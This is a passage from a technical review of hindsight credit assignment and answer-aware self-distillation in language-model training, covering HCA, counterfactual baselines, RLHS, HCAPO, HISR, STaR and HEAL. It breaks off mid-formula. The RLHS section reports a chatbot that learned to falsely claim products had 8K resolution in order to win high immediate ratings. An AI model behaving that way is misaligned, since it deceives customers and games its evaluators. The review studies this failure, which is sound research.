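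Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turn the question around and ask how likely the action was, given how things ended. Let π(a | x) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state x, and let h(a | x, z) be the probability that it took a, given that the return turned out to be z. Bayes' rule gives

h(a | x, z) / π(a | x) = P(z | x, a) / P(z | x).

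If the ratio is 1, the action made no difference to the chance of that return. If it is above 1, the action made the return more likely. They then prove that the advantage, or expected gain over the policy's average return, equals

A(x, a) = E[(1 − π(a | x) / h(a | x, Z)) · Z],

where the average runs over trajectories in which the policy took a, and Z is the return of each.

Suppose a coding agent either reproduces a bug before editing or edits right away. A successful run has a return of 1 and a failed run has a return of 0. The agent succeeds in half of all runs.

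| | Reproduce first | Edit right away |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand, π | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Success rate after this action | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Probability given success, h | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Credit in a successful run, 1 − π/h | 0.375 | −0.25 |
| Credit in a failed run | 0 | 0 |
| Average credit | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The averages are exactly right, at 0.80 − 0.50 and 0.40 − 0.50. An agent that edits right away and succeeds gets negative credit, because success is rarer after that action. So a label can depend on the outcome without simply rewarding whatever preceded a success. But this requires the probability h, which describes many runs from the same state, so a labeller can't determine it from a single run.

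A second version of the method uses later states instead of the final return. It multiplies each later reward by h/π, so rewards the action did not affect cancel out of the advantage. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small artificial problems. In one, two actions led to states with overlapping random rewards, and both versions learned faster than a standard method. When the researchers hid which state the agent had reached, the state-based version no longer learned faster, because the states it observed no longer distinguished the actions.

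### The independence condition

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) puts later information into the baseline. In its example, Alice joins a football game with strangers and plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. Ordinary training would make everything Alice did more likely, because her team won. If the baseline takes Megan's skill into account, it already predicts a win, so Alice gets little credit. Using Megan's skill afterwards is fair, even though Alice could not have known it beforehand, because nothing Alice did caused it.

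Some invented win probabilities show the effect. Alice plays well half the time, and half of all teammates are strong.

| | Strong teammate | Weak teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays well | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Alice plays badly | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the ordinary baseline is 0.5, so playing badly and winning earns +0.5. If the baseline is instead 0.8 for games with a strong teammate and 0.2 for the others, playing badly and winning with a strong teammate earns only +0.2. The average credit for playing badly is −0.1 with either baseline, but the second baseline makes the credit less noisy, reducing the mean squared credit from 0.25 to 0.16.

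The algebra shows when this is safe. Let X be the state, A the action and Φ the later information. The contribution of one step to the update is S · (G − V(X, Φ)), where V(X, Φ) is the expected return given both X and Φ, and S = ∇ log π(A | X) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes A more likely. The baseline leaves the average update alone if the average of S · V(X, Φ) is zero. For fixed X and Φ, that average is

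V(X, Φ) · Σ P(a | X, Φ) ∇ log π(a | X), summed over actions a.

If Φ is independent of the action given the state, then P(a | X, Φ) is just π(a | X). Each term becomes ∇π(a | X), and these gradients sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Mesnard and colleagues also prove that under this condition the squared credit is, on average, no larger than with the ordinary baseline. If Φ contains information about the action, the sum may not be zero, and the baseline can push the policy in the wrong direction.

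A baseline that uses something the action affected can even reverse what training teaches. Suppose the baseline uses whether Alice's team took an early lead, which happens whenever Alice plays well or her teammate is strong. Teams with an early lead win 63% of the time and teams without one win 10%. When Alice plays well, her team always leads, so her average credit is 0.60 − 0.63, or −0.03. When she plays badly, her team leads half the time, so the average baseline is 0.37 and her average credit is 0.40 − 0.37, or +0.03. Training would teach Alice to play badly, although playing well raises her chance of winning by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. The baseline misleads because Alice's own play helps cause the early lead, even though the lead may look like harmless context for judging a game.

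In the extreme case, Φ determines the return G. The baseline then equals G, so every action's advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness.

A developer who knows how strongly Φ depends on the action can correct for that dependence. Multiplying the baseline by π(A | X) / P(A | X, Φ) makes the average update correct, and the return-based formula of Harutyunyan and colleagues is the special case in which Φ is the return. The correction requires accurate probabilities, fails if Φ rules out an action that the policy might have taken, and can add noise. These problems don't arise when Φ is independent of the action, but the developer has to ensure that it is.

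Mesnard and colleagues do this during training. One network summarises the whole trajectory as Φ, and a second predicts the action from the state and Φ. The first network is penalised whenever Φ lets the second predict the action better than the policy's own probabilities would. In a test problem where the reward was partly random, weakening this penalty sharply reduced performance. Even at full strength, the penalty did not make Φ perfectly independent of the action. When they removed almost all the randomness from the reward, their method did worse than the ordinary one because it attributed to luck some of the reward that the action had produced.

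The benefit is largest where luck affects the score much more than the action does. In one of their games, an agent can pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second, and open a door in the third for 1 point if it has the key. Every apple in a given episode is worth either 1 point or 10. For an agent that collects all the apples, the ordinary baseline is 55, so picking up the key gets a credit of +46 when apples are worth 10 points and −44 when they are worth 1. Ignoring the key gets +45 or −45. If the baseline includes the apples' actual value, picking up the key gets a credit of 1 and ignoring it gets 0 in both cases. Standard training needed about three billion steps in the game to open the door 80% of the time, while the hindsight baseline solved the task quickly and consistently.

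### Evaluators who have seen the consequences

The second claim concerns judgement instead of variance. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a model for raising false hopes. In their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before rating the advice.

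Liang and colleagues' main experiment simulates a shop. A customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products whose specifications only the chatbot can read. A larger language model plays the customer, decides what to buy and compares pairs of conversations. Under immediate feedback, it compares them straight after deciding. Under what they call partial hindsight, it is first told whether the product it bought meets the requirement, but if it bought nothing, it gets no further information. They score true utility as −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid for a suitable purchase.

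When a 7-billion-parameter chatbot was trained with immediate feedback, its ratings rose while its utility fell. On a scale from −1 to 1, it ended with an average rating of 0.97 and a utility of −0.71. When trained with partial hindsight instead, it ended with a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. In one example, a customer was choosing among televisions, none of which had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with immediate feedback said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

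Liang and colleagues then tested an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 200 people, half of whom used each version.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had little reason to prefer the honest one.

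An independence condition matters here too. The chatbot's advice should affect the outcome by influencing which product the customer buys. But once the customer has chosen, the chatbot's description of the product must not affect the simulated result. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. An inaccurate simulator still adds errors, but the chatbot cannot exploit them. When they used the chatbot's own, weaker model as the simulator, utility after training was still positive, at 0.12.

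The experiment is strong evidence against immediate ratings when the evaluator can't check the advice, but weaker evidence that evaluators need to see the ending. The customer was fooled because the specifications were hidden, and an evaluator who had them could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution before any purchase. For step labels, this suggests comparing labellers who see the ending with labellers who see everything the model saw when it took the step, which the study did not do. If the second group does as well, the ending helps only by making up for context the labeller lacked.

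Whether later information improves a label also depends on what the label is meant to measure. Liang and colleagues want to measure whether the advice served the customer, which is a matter of consequences. In some of their cases, the chatbot did not know whether a product had the feature, so even a reasonable, honest recommendation could earn a low rating.

### Errors that show only in what they cause

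The third claim is that some mistakes look exactly like correct steps when they happen. Harutyunyan and colleagues built a small problem in which the agent makes one choice, then passes through states that look the same whichever option it took. Only the last state shows whether the choice earned a reward or a penalty. No judge could determine which option was better from the record before that state.

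A method that estimates value from the next few states failed on this problem because those states look alike. Waiting for the full return worked, but performance fell as random rewards were added along the way. Looking back from the final state was the most robust method, because that state reveals the first choice and the random rewards in between do not affect it. Looking back from the total return was no better than the standard method, since the total included all the noise. The best later fact to use is therefore one that reflects the effect of the action and little else.

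The problem isolates the argument, but it is artificial, with two actions and a fixed rule that the agent can learn by repetition. In an equivalent case, a coding agent might change a shared configuration file and break a different program twenty steps later. The failure shows that the change was harmful, but it was careless only if something in the prefix, such as an earlier search result, had already mentioned the other program.

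### Outcome weights in agent training

Several methods from 2026 apply hindsight credit assignment to language-model agents. *GraphHCA* (2026) points out that the hard part is estimating h. The original method trained a separate model to predict the action, which is manageable when there are only a few possible actions but not when an action can be any piece of text.

HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), inserts the successful final state into the prompt of the agent's own model and measures the probability that the model then assigns to each action the agent took. In principle the next step is to divide this by the action's original probability, but HCAPO divides by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the run. The justification is that an action's original probability equals its hindsight probability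 averaged over all possible outcomes. That is true, but HCAPO computes a different average, over the actions in one run.

In an example run with two actions, the routine action has a probability of 0.9 both before and after the model learns the outcome, while the decisive action's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The correct ratios of later to earlier probability are 1 and 4. HCAPO instead divides the later probabilities by their average, 0.65, and gets weights of 1.4 for the routine action and 0.6 for the decisive one. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) identifies the missing division by the earlier probability and restores it. The method scores each action with and without the final observation in the prompt, takes the ratio, and divides it by the run's average ratio, which gives weights of 0.4 and 1.6 in this example. The paper describes these weights as measures of "retrospective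 relevance rather than causal contribution".

Both methods improve on GRPO, the usual baseline, which gives every action in a run the same credit based on how the run did against other attempts at the task. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate from 77.6% to 91.4% in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and from 66.1% to 73.8% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE reached 96.4% in ALFWorld and 79.4% in WebShop, about 9 and 11 percentage points above HCAPO at that size. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the figures for competing methods from other teams' papers, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

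Neither training objective contains a term for independence. A method that reweights by h/π does not strictly need one, but it does need accurate probabilities, and a language model's reaction to a hint in its prompt may be a poor estimate of how often the action precedes success. Both methods also replace any negative step credit in a successful run with zero, to avoid discouraging actions that worked. If a failed run earns no reward, its weighted returns are all zero, so none of its steps can score above average. The outcome therefore restricts the sign of each step's extra credit, which can't be negative after a success or positive after a failure. Even a useless detour in a successful run gets zero at worst. In the bug-fixing example above, replacing negative credit with zero would erase the −0.25 that made the average correct.

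Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HISR*, give the hindsight model far more to read. They hide one of the agent's responses and train a model to reconstruct it from the rest of the run, including all later actions and observations. The importance of a response is

z = exp((1/β) · average over its tokens of log(p_hindsight / p_policy)),

where p_policy comes from a model that has seen only the prefix and β, set to 0.3, exaggerates the differences. GPT-4o divides each run into segments, one for each subgoal, and the importance of a segment is the sum over its turns. A separate reward model splits the final outcome among the segments, and the importance scores then rescale those shares.

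The ablations make it possible to isolate the effect of the hindsight weights.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Best earlier method | HISR without hindsight weights | HISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| VirtualHome, another simulated household | 247 | 53.4 | 55.1 | 59.1 |
| WebShop | 200 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 69.1 |

The weights helped modestly on all three. The gain on ALFWorld was four tasks, but success on tasks that involve heating an object fell from 78.3% to 65.2%.

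Lu and colleagues did not test whether the later text reveals the hidden action, but their examples suggest that it does. After an agent cleans a bowl at a sink, the next observation is a sentence confirming that it cleaned the bowl at the sink. A model given this text can reconstruct the action almost perfectly, whether or not the action mattered. With p_hindsight close to 1, the ratio is roughly 1/p_policy, which measures only how unlikely the action was under the policy.

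One of the published runs fits this explanation. An agent has to cool a pot and put it on a stove burner, but it begins with a pointless trip to the toaster. That turn gets an importance of 0.209. The segment in which the agent cools the pot gets 0.409 over three turns, or 0.136 per turn. No segment in the run has a higher average per turn than the trip to the toaster. One run proves little, however, and the weights may instead help because they move some credit to earlier segments from the last ones, which get most of it from the reward model. Training with 1/p_policy alone as the weight would show how much of the gain comes from hindsight.

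### Conditions for step labels

All the mathematical results concern value or the change in value. For those targets, the baseline can include a later fact if that fact is independent of the step given the prefix. The coding run with the missing last row shows how to apply this condition to step 2, the choice to open export_options.py.

| Later fact | Independent of the choice at step 2? |
|---|---|
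| Which file contains the fault | Yes, because it was fixed before the run began |
| A server failure that interrupted the tests | Yes, if it would have happened anyway |
| The text of export_options.py, as it appears in the record | No: the text was fixed, but its presence shows that the agent opened the file |
| The number of steps in the run | No, because the detour added one |
| Whether the tests passed | No, if the choice affected the chance of success |

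Later information that is acceptable in a baseline can still make a single label an unfair verdict on the agent's judgement. Suppose the bug report and file names leave a 40% chance that the fault is in the options file and a 60% chance that it is in csv_writer.py. The agent picks each file half the time, and succeeds in 90% of runs if it opens the right file first and 70% if it opens the wrong one. Opening the options file first then leads to success 78% of the time, compared with an average of 80%, so its true advantage is −0.02. The expected credit for that step is −0.1 in a repository where the fault is in csv_writer.py, which is five times too harsh, and +0.1 where the fault is in the options file. Over many repositories, the credits average to the true advantage of −0.02. Training on thousands of different bugs therefore still teaches the right lesson, even though the individual labels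 are unreliable as judgements of the agent's decisions.

This averaging does not help validity labels. The reference answer to the algebra problem is fixed before the policy writes anything, so it is independent of every step and could safely enter a baseline. But a baseline works because its effect cancels across the actions the policy might have taken. A validity label judges a single step, so any effect the reference answer has on the label does not cancel.

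The diagnostic argument also applies to labels for validity and for reasonableness at the time, but under a stricter condition. The labeller may use the ending to decide where to look, but must base the label on something a reader could confirm from the prefix alone. Even then, the labels still depend on the outcome unless labellers examine successful runs as closely as failed ones.

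## Learning from a teacher that sees the answer

In the methods so far, a policy writes the steps and a separate judge evaluates them. Knowledge of the answer can also enter training through the steps themselves, if a teacher that has the answer writes them and the policy learns to imitate them.

STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) is the best-known early example. A model attempts a set of problems, and the developer trains it on the solutions that reached the right answer. In a step called *rationalisation*, the model retries each problem it failed, this time with the correct answer in the prompt, and writes reasoning that leads to that answer. The developer then removes the answer from the prompt and trains the model on this reasoning as if the model had produced it without seeing the answer.

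Rationalisation lets a model learn from problems it cannot yet solve, but the reasoning may make sense only to a reader who has the answer. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example: "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36."

Less obvious cases can pass every check. A model told that a pen costs 5 dollars might write: "Try p = 5. A notebook then costs 8, and 2 × 8 + 3 × 5 = 31, so a pen costs 5." Every statement is true and the arithmetic confirms the answer, but the solution gives no reason for trying 5 first. A model trained on it learns to start by naming the answer, which, without the hint, works only on problems that it has memorised or can solve at a glance.

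### Self-distillation step by step

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher that has the answer does not write a solution. It only scores the student's. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, describe the version that Zhao and colleagues published earlier that year:

1. The student, a language model, reads problem x and samples a solution y.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, reads the problem, a reference solution r and an instruction to reason its own way to the answer.
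3. At each position n of the student's solution, the teacher assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The student does the same without the reference.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Writing y₍<n₎ for the student's text before position n, the objective is to minimise the average over sampled solutions of

(1/|y|) Σₙ Σᵥ p_T(v | x, r, y₍<n₎) · log [p_T(v | x, r, y₍<n₎) / p_S(v | x, y₍<n₎)],

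where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities and v runs over the vocabulary. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Zhao and colleagues also cap each term so that no single token dominates.

Without the cap, the derivative of the inner sum with respect to the student's raw score for token v is p_S(v) − p_T(v). If the student gives "wait" a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 2%, training lowers the student's score for "wait".

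The method doesn't need a larger model as a teacher, and it gives feedback on every token of a solution. For each problem, Zhao and colleagues sampled one solution of at most 1,024 tokens, while GRPO used eight solutions of up to 16,000 tokens each.

Shen and colleagues, whose analysis Robert and Qader summarise, worked out what this feedback measures. Teacher and student start as the same model, so if the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule gives

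log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)] = log [P(r | x, y₍<n₎, v) / P(r | x, y₍<n₎)].

A token therefore gains more probability the more it points towards the reference solution. The ratio used here is the same kind as in hindsight credit assignment, with the reference solution in place of the outcome. Words such as "wait" and "maybe" lose probability because a writer who has the solution rarely needs them.

### Why a perfect teacher can mislead

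This can go wrong even if the teacher never makes a mistake. In a small game, for example, a prize is behind one of two doors with equal probability. The player can open a door immediately, or first look through a window that shows where the prize is. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 1, and looking through the window subtracts 0.1.

| Player | First action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
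| Teacher that knows where the prize is | Opens the right door | 1.0 |
| Student that copies the teacher as well as it can | Opens a door at random | 0.5 |
| Best player without that knowledge | Looks through the window | 0.9 |

At the start, the student's view is the same wherever the prize is. Writing h for that view and z for the position of the prize, the average KL divergence is smallest when

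p_S(v | h) = E[p_T(v | h, z) | h],

the same kind of average that a PRM learns from step labels. The teacher opens the left door in half of all games and the right door in the other half, so the student learns to do each half the time. It never learns to look, because the teacher never looks.

Scoring the student's own attempts doesn't solve this. If the student looks first, the teacher still gives opening a door a higher probability than looking, so training makes looking less likely. Suppose the teacher is slightly uncertain and gives 98% to the right door, 1% to the wrong one and 1% to looking. The student then learns to look in 1% of games. Some versions of the method swap the teacher and student in the KL divergence, which raises the rate to only about 5%.

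Training on the student's own successes has the opposite effect. Suppose a student looks in half its games and guesses in the rest. It wins every game in which it looks and half of those in which it guesses, so two-thirds of its wins begin with a look, and training on them makes looking more common. STaR does this when it trains on unaided solutions. In its rationalised solutions, the student has been given the answer and opens the right door immediately.

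The coding run has the same structure. A teacher that has read the repair opens csv_writer.py immediately. A student that copies the teacher across thousands of repositories learns to open a plausible file without first searching the code for "export".

Researchers in robotics and imitation learning had already studied this problem. Robert and Qader cite Weihs and colleagues, who named it the *imitation gap* and proved that copying an expert with extra information can produce a poor policy. But in *Learning by Cheating*, a driving agent with only a camera successfully imitated one that had learned with the exact position of everything around it. The camera image showed most of the information given to the agent it imitated. Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information is safe when the student can reconstruct it from what it can observe in use.

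In mathematics, the problem already determines the answer, so a student with unlimited computation could match the teacher exactly. A real model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and at first it cannot distinguish problems whose solutions will later diverge. It finds out more by writing out steps in which it tries a case, checks the result and goes back if necessary. The teacher doesn't need these steps because it already sees the answer.

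### Students that stop checking themselves

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) first measured how an informed model writes. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it solved between one-eighth and one-half of the time, varied what else was in the prompt, and counted ten words in its responses that tend to signal uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

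| Added to the problem | Correct | Average tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a correct solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A solution the model wrote after reading a full one | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution, including the reasoning behind it | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then trained two copies of the model on 800 correct solutions each, one with solutions from the first row of the table and the other with solutions from the last. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the original model scored 54.8%, the copy trained on unaided solutions scored 51.0%, and the copy trained on informed ones scored 20.2%. On an easier test set of 500 problems from MATH, the scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%, in the same order.

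Every training solution had the correct answer, so checking answers would not have prevented this. But the informed solutions were only about a sixth as long, so the student may simply have learned to write less. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of removing expressed uncertainty. It trained five models on their own correct solutions, written with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. All five got worse on AIME 2024, and the largest fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. Training on text without visible doubt can evidently lower accuracy even when no reference solution is involved.

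Self-distillation can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues applied SDPO, a closely related method, to the same 7-billion-parameter model and gave the teacher full solutions as context. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% in relative terms, whereas training with GRPO raised it slightly. Accuracy fell less when they gave the teacher only the final write-ups.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student from Qwen3, an openly available model family, with and without a reference solution in the teacher's prompt, and averaged the scores over three competition test sets.

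| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Larger teacher, no reference | 39.2% |
| Same larger teacher, with reference | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student as teacher, with reference | 30.8% |

The same larger teacher produced a gain without the reference and a loss with it. Kaur and colleagues also tested self-distillation on four other *thinking models*, which write long reasoning before they answer. All four lost between 0.8 and 5.7 percentage points of accuracy.

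The effect of training depended on how long the student's solutions could be. When Kaur and colleagues limited solutions to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the trained students matched or outperformed the original models. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, they matched the original models or did worse. The teacher kept a high success rate with short solutions because it could see the reference. The students learned to write shorter solutions without gaining the information that made short solutions sufficient for the teacher. Testing only at short lengths would have made the training look successful.

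To find where the teacher's influence was strongest, Kaur and colleagues counted *forks*, positions where the teacher gave every possible next token a probability below 25%. At a fork, the reasoning could go in several directions. In one thinking model, giving the teacher a full reference solution lowered the median share of forks from about 8.3% to 3.5%. In a comparable model without long reasoning, the share stayed near 6%. The trained thinking models also wrote fewer words of doubt and correction, even after accounting for their shorter solutions.

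These results fit the two-door account, but they don't show that losing particular words causes the damage. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that informed teachers lowered the probability of such words both in training that helped the student and in training that harmed it. Reducing the training pressure on those words barely changed how often the student used them. The words may disappear because of a broader change in how the student reasons.

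### What the reference contributes

Early studies often evaluated self-distillation by comparing the student with the same model before self-distillation. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reference, because the teacher and student often differ in another way. Qwen3 models, for example, can answer directly or think first. In Zhao and colleagues' original set-up, the student answered directly while the teacher scored it in thinking mode, so the student could have learned from the teacher even without a reference.

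Zhang, Chow and colleagues measured this effect. For each of 5,319 problems, they prepared six references that ended in the same answer but included different amounts of reasoning. They compared these with no reference and with an answer from a different problem. The student, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered directly in training but generated reasoning before answering in testing.

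| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Gain over the untrained model, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| Correct answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Ordered key points | 284 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| Full reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

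Most of the gain occurred without any reference. The polished solution added another 1.3 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing six references. In a second model family, the full reasoning added 2 points midway through training, so references can help. By the end of training, however, every version of that student had fallen below its starting point.

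In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) got a more striking result with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student that answered directly throughout. Its average score on four mathematics test sets rose from 35.6% to 59.5% after training with the correct reference solutions, and from 35.6% to 67.6% after training with solutions to other problems.

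A solution to the wrong problem cannot give the teacher the answer, but it can still influence how the teacher writes. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), whose full title calls these teachers "Thinking Switches", Shrestha and Tessier found that the student's predictions moved more towards the original model's thinking mode than in the direction the reference suggested. Much of this similarity remained when they calculated it with the wrong problem in the teacher's prompt, so they caution against treating it as proof of what the student learned.

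The two-door account may explain why the score is higher with mismatched references. A teacher given the solution to a different problem has no more useful information than the student, so it still has to search and check in the ways the student needs to learn. This is only a conjecture, because a mismatched reference also changes the teacher's style and confidence, and either could affect the score.

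If a full solution gives away too much, a vaguer hint might work better. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of context for Qwen3 students of three sizes. A *framing* describes how to look at the problem without naming a method, and a *category* gives only the problem's area and the kind of object involved. The table shows average accuracy on three competition test sets.

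| What the teacher saw | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |

A category hint averaging 18 tokens was about as useful as a 657-token solution. For the two larger students, the framing and the category each beat the full solution on average over three training runs. The differences are small, and each figure uses the best of eight checkpoints per test set, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. The study had no condition without a reference, so it doesn't show how much the hints contributed.

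The teacher can also be shown a critique of the student's own attempt instead of the reference solution. Robert and Qader report an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a separate model wrote this critique by copying the student's correct steps and rewriting only the wrong ones. Students scored 5.3 points higher when the teacher saw the critique than when it saw the reference solution. The reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities at every token, including in steps that were already right, while the critique changed them mainly where the student had gone wrong.

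Robert and Qader rank the bare answer as the riskiest kind of context because the student cannot reconstruct it, though they note that their evidence is incomplete. In one of the studies behind the ranking, which used a larger teacher, the answer alone gave 59.5% on a general knowledge test, against 63.0% with no privileged information and 71.3% with step-by-step hints. When the teacher was a copy of the student, however, Kaur and colleagues found that the bare answer did less damage than a full solution, and Tian and colleagues found the two almost equal for larger students. A teacher that has only the answer still has to work out how to reach it, so it probably stays more uncertain as it reasons.

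### Why the same method helps and harms

Kaur et al. and Tian et al. each trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with full reference solutions and tested it on AIME 2025. Its score fell from 39.8% to 30.2% in Kaur et al.'s study but rose from 36.4% to 43.3% in Tian et al.'s. The most important difference is probably that Kaur et al. had the student think at length during training, while Tian et al. had it answer directly.

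Zhang, Chow and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the problems, references and final test the same and changing only how the student responded during training. In both model families, performance improved after training on direct answers and declined after training on long reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which included all of a direct answer but only the start of a long one. Kaur and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy stayed at 59% when it trained on direct answers and fell to 53% when it trained with thinking on.

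A teacher that sees the answer discourages checking. This does little harm to a student that answers directly, because it does little checking, and it can pick up useful habits from the teacher. The harm is greater for a student that reasons before answering, because it already has those habits and the teacher discourages them.

Self-distillation shortened answers in both chemistry and mathematics, but it made them more accurate in chemistry and less accurate in mathematics. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to how much the tasks vary. On a narrow set of similar tasks, a student can learn the shortcuts that an informed teacher takes, because the same shortcuts work in testing. New competition problems require the student to search for a solution again.

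Some of the disagreement is probably noise. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and Robert and Qader cite differences of up to 15 points between two runs of the same model with different random seeds. Noise could explain the small differences between kinds of hint, but the fall from 54.8% to 20.2% is too large to be chance.

### Mentions of material the student never saw

A student can also copy its teacher's references to the privileged material. If the teacher's prompt contains a hint, phrases such as "according to the hint" become likely, and the student may learn to write them even though it has no hint.

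Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, saw a sign of this risk in agents that planned trips and handled customer-service requests. They gave the teacher information from a stronger model's successful runs, such as the list of tools it had called. Early in the project, they noticed that the teacher and student differed especially strongly on a few tokens that referred to this information, such as "hint", so they added a penalty for using those tokens. They kept the penalty in their final experiments, although it made little difference to the agents' success rates.

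Other researchers have tried to limit leakage in mathematical self-distillation. Robert and Qader describe a method called AR-OPD that compares a teacher shown the first half of a solution with one shown all of it. The student learns from

q = p_half + 0.6 · (p_full − p_half),

so it receives only part of the shift that comes from seeing the ending. This reduced the number of shortcuts by more than 20%. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) filters the training text itself. A judge model labels each proposed correction as self-contained, dependent on its source or invalid, without being told which kind of context produced it, and only self-contained corrections become training targets.

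A student trained by a teacher that saw the answer could lose the habits of checking its work that Kim and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues studied, without ever mentioning the answer or a hint. Searching its output for phrases like "the hint" would not detect this loss.

Training did improve Penaloza and colleagues' agents, however. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 27.5% on the trip-planning test, self-distillation scored 37.5%, and the researchers' main method, π-Distill, scored up to 44.1%. On airline requests, which were not part of the training, self-distillation scored 14.0% and reinforcement learning 6.7%, though these scores varied considerably between runs.

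Two features of the design may explain the better results. First, the stronger model had no privileged information when it produced the runs, so it had to look up a customer's identity before finding the order, and its list of tool calls includes that look-up. In the two-door game, this is like giving the teacher a record of a player who looked through the window first. Second, the objective also includes the reward for completing the task, so the student can learn that a look-up leads to success even if the teacher would skip it.

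π-Distill adds another safeguard by training the teacher too. The teacher maximises its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the student, and the student learns from the teacher's runs. In the two-door game, opening the right door immediately takes the teacher away from a student that cannot tell the doors apart, so the penalty makes looking more attractive. Suppose training alternates between finding the best such teacher and having the student copy it. The teacher's probability for each course of action is then proportional to the student's probability times exp(return/β). Looking becomes more common in each round if

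exp(0.9/β) > (exp(1/β) + 1)/2,

which holds when β is above about 0.14. Below that, looking dies out. A strong enough penalty can therefore make an informed teacher behave in a way that an uninformed student can use, but a weak one leaves the original problem in place.

### Solutions repaired with the answer

HEAL, the method of Zhang, Yan and colleagues, returns to STaR's approach of writing whole solutions with the answer in hand, but tries to limit how much the answer shapes them. A 32-billion-parameter teacher first makes 30 unaided attempts at each of 919 competition problems. If fewer than 15 succeed, it tries again with the answer in the prompt. If at most one succeeds, HEAL also repairs some of the failed attempts:

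1. It looks in the first third of a failed attempt for the step at which the teacher's uncertainty about the next token rises most.
2. It keeps everything before that step.
3. It gives the teacher this beginning together with the correct answer, and the teacher writes the rest.

The beginning of a repaired solution therefore comes from a model that did not have the answer. The rest does not, so HEAL applies a filter. For each step sₜ, it calculates

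Rₜ = (how surprising sₜ is, given the steps before it) / (how uncertain the answer still is after sₜ, plus 0.01).

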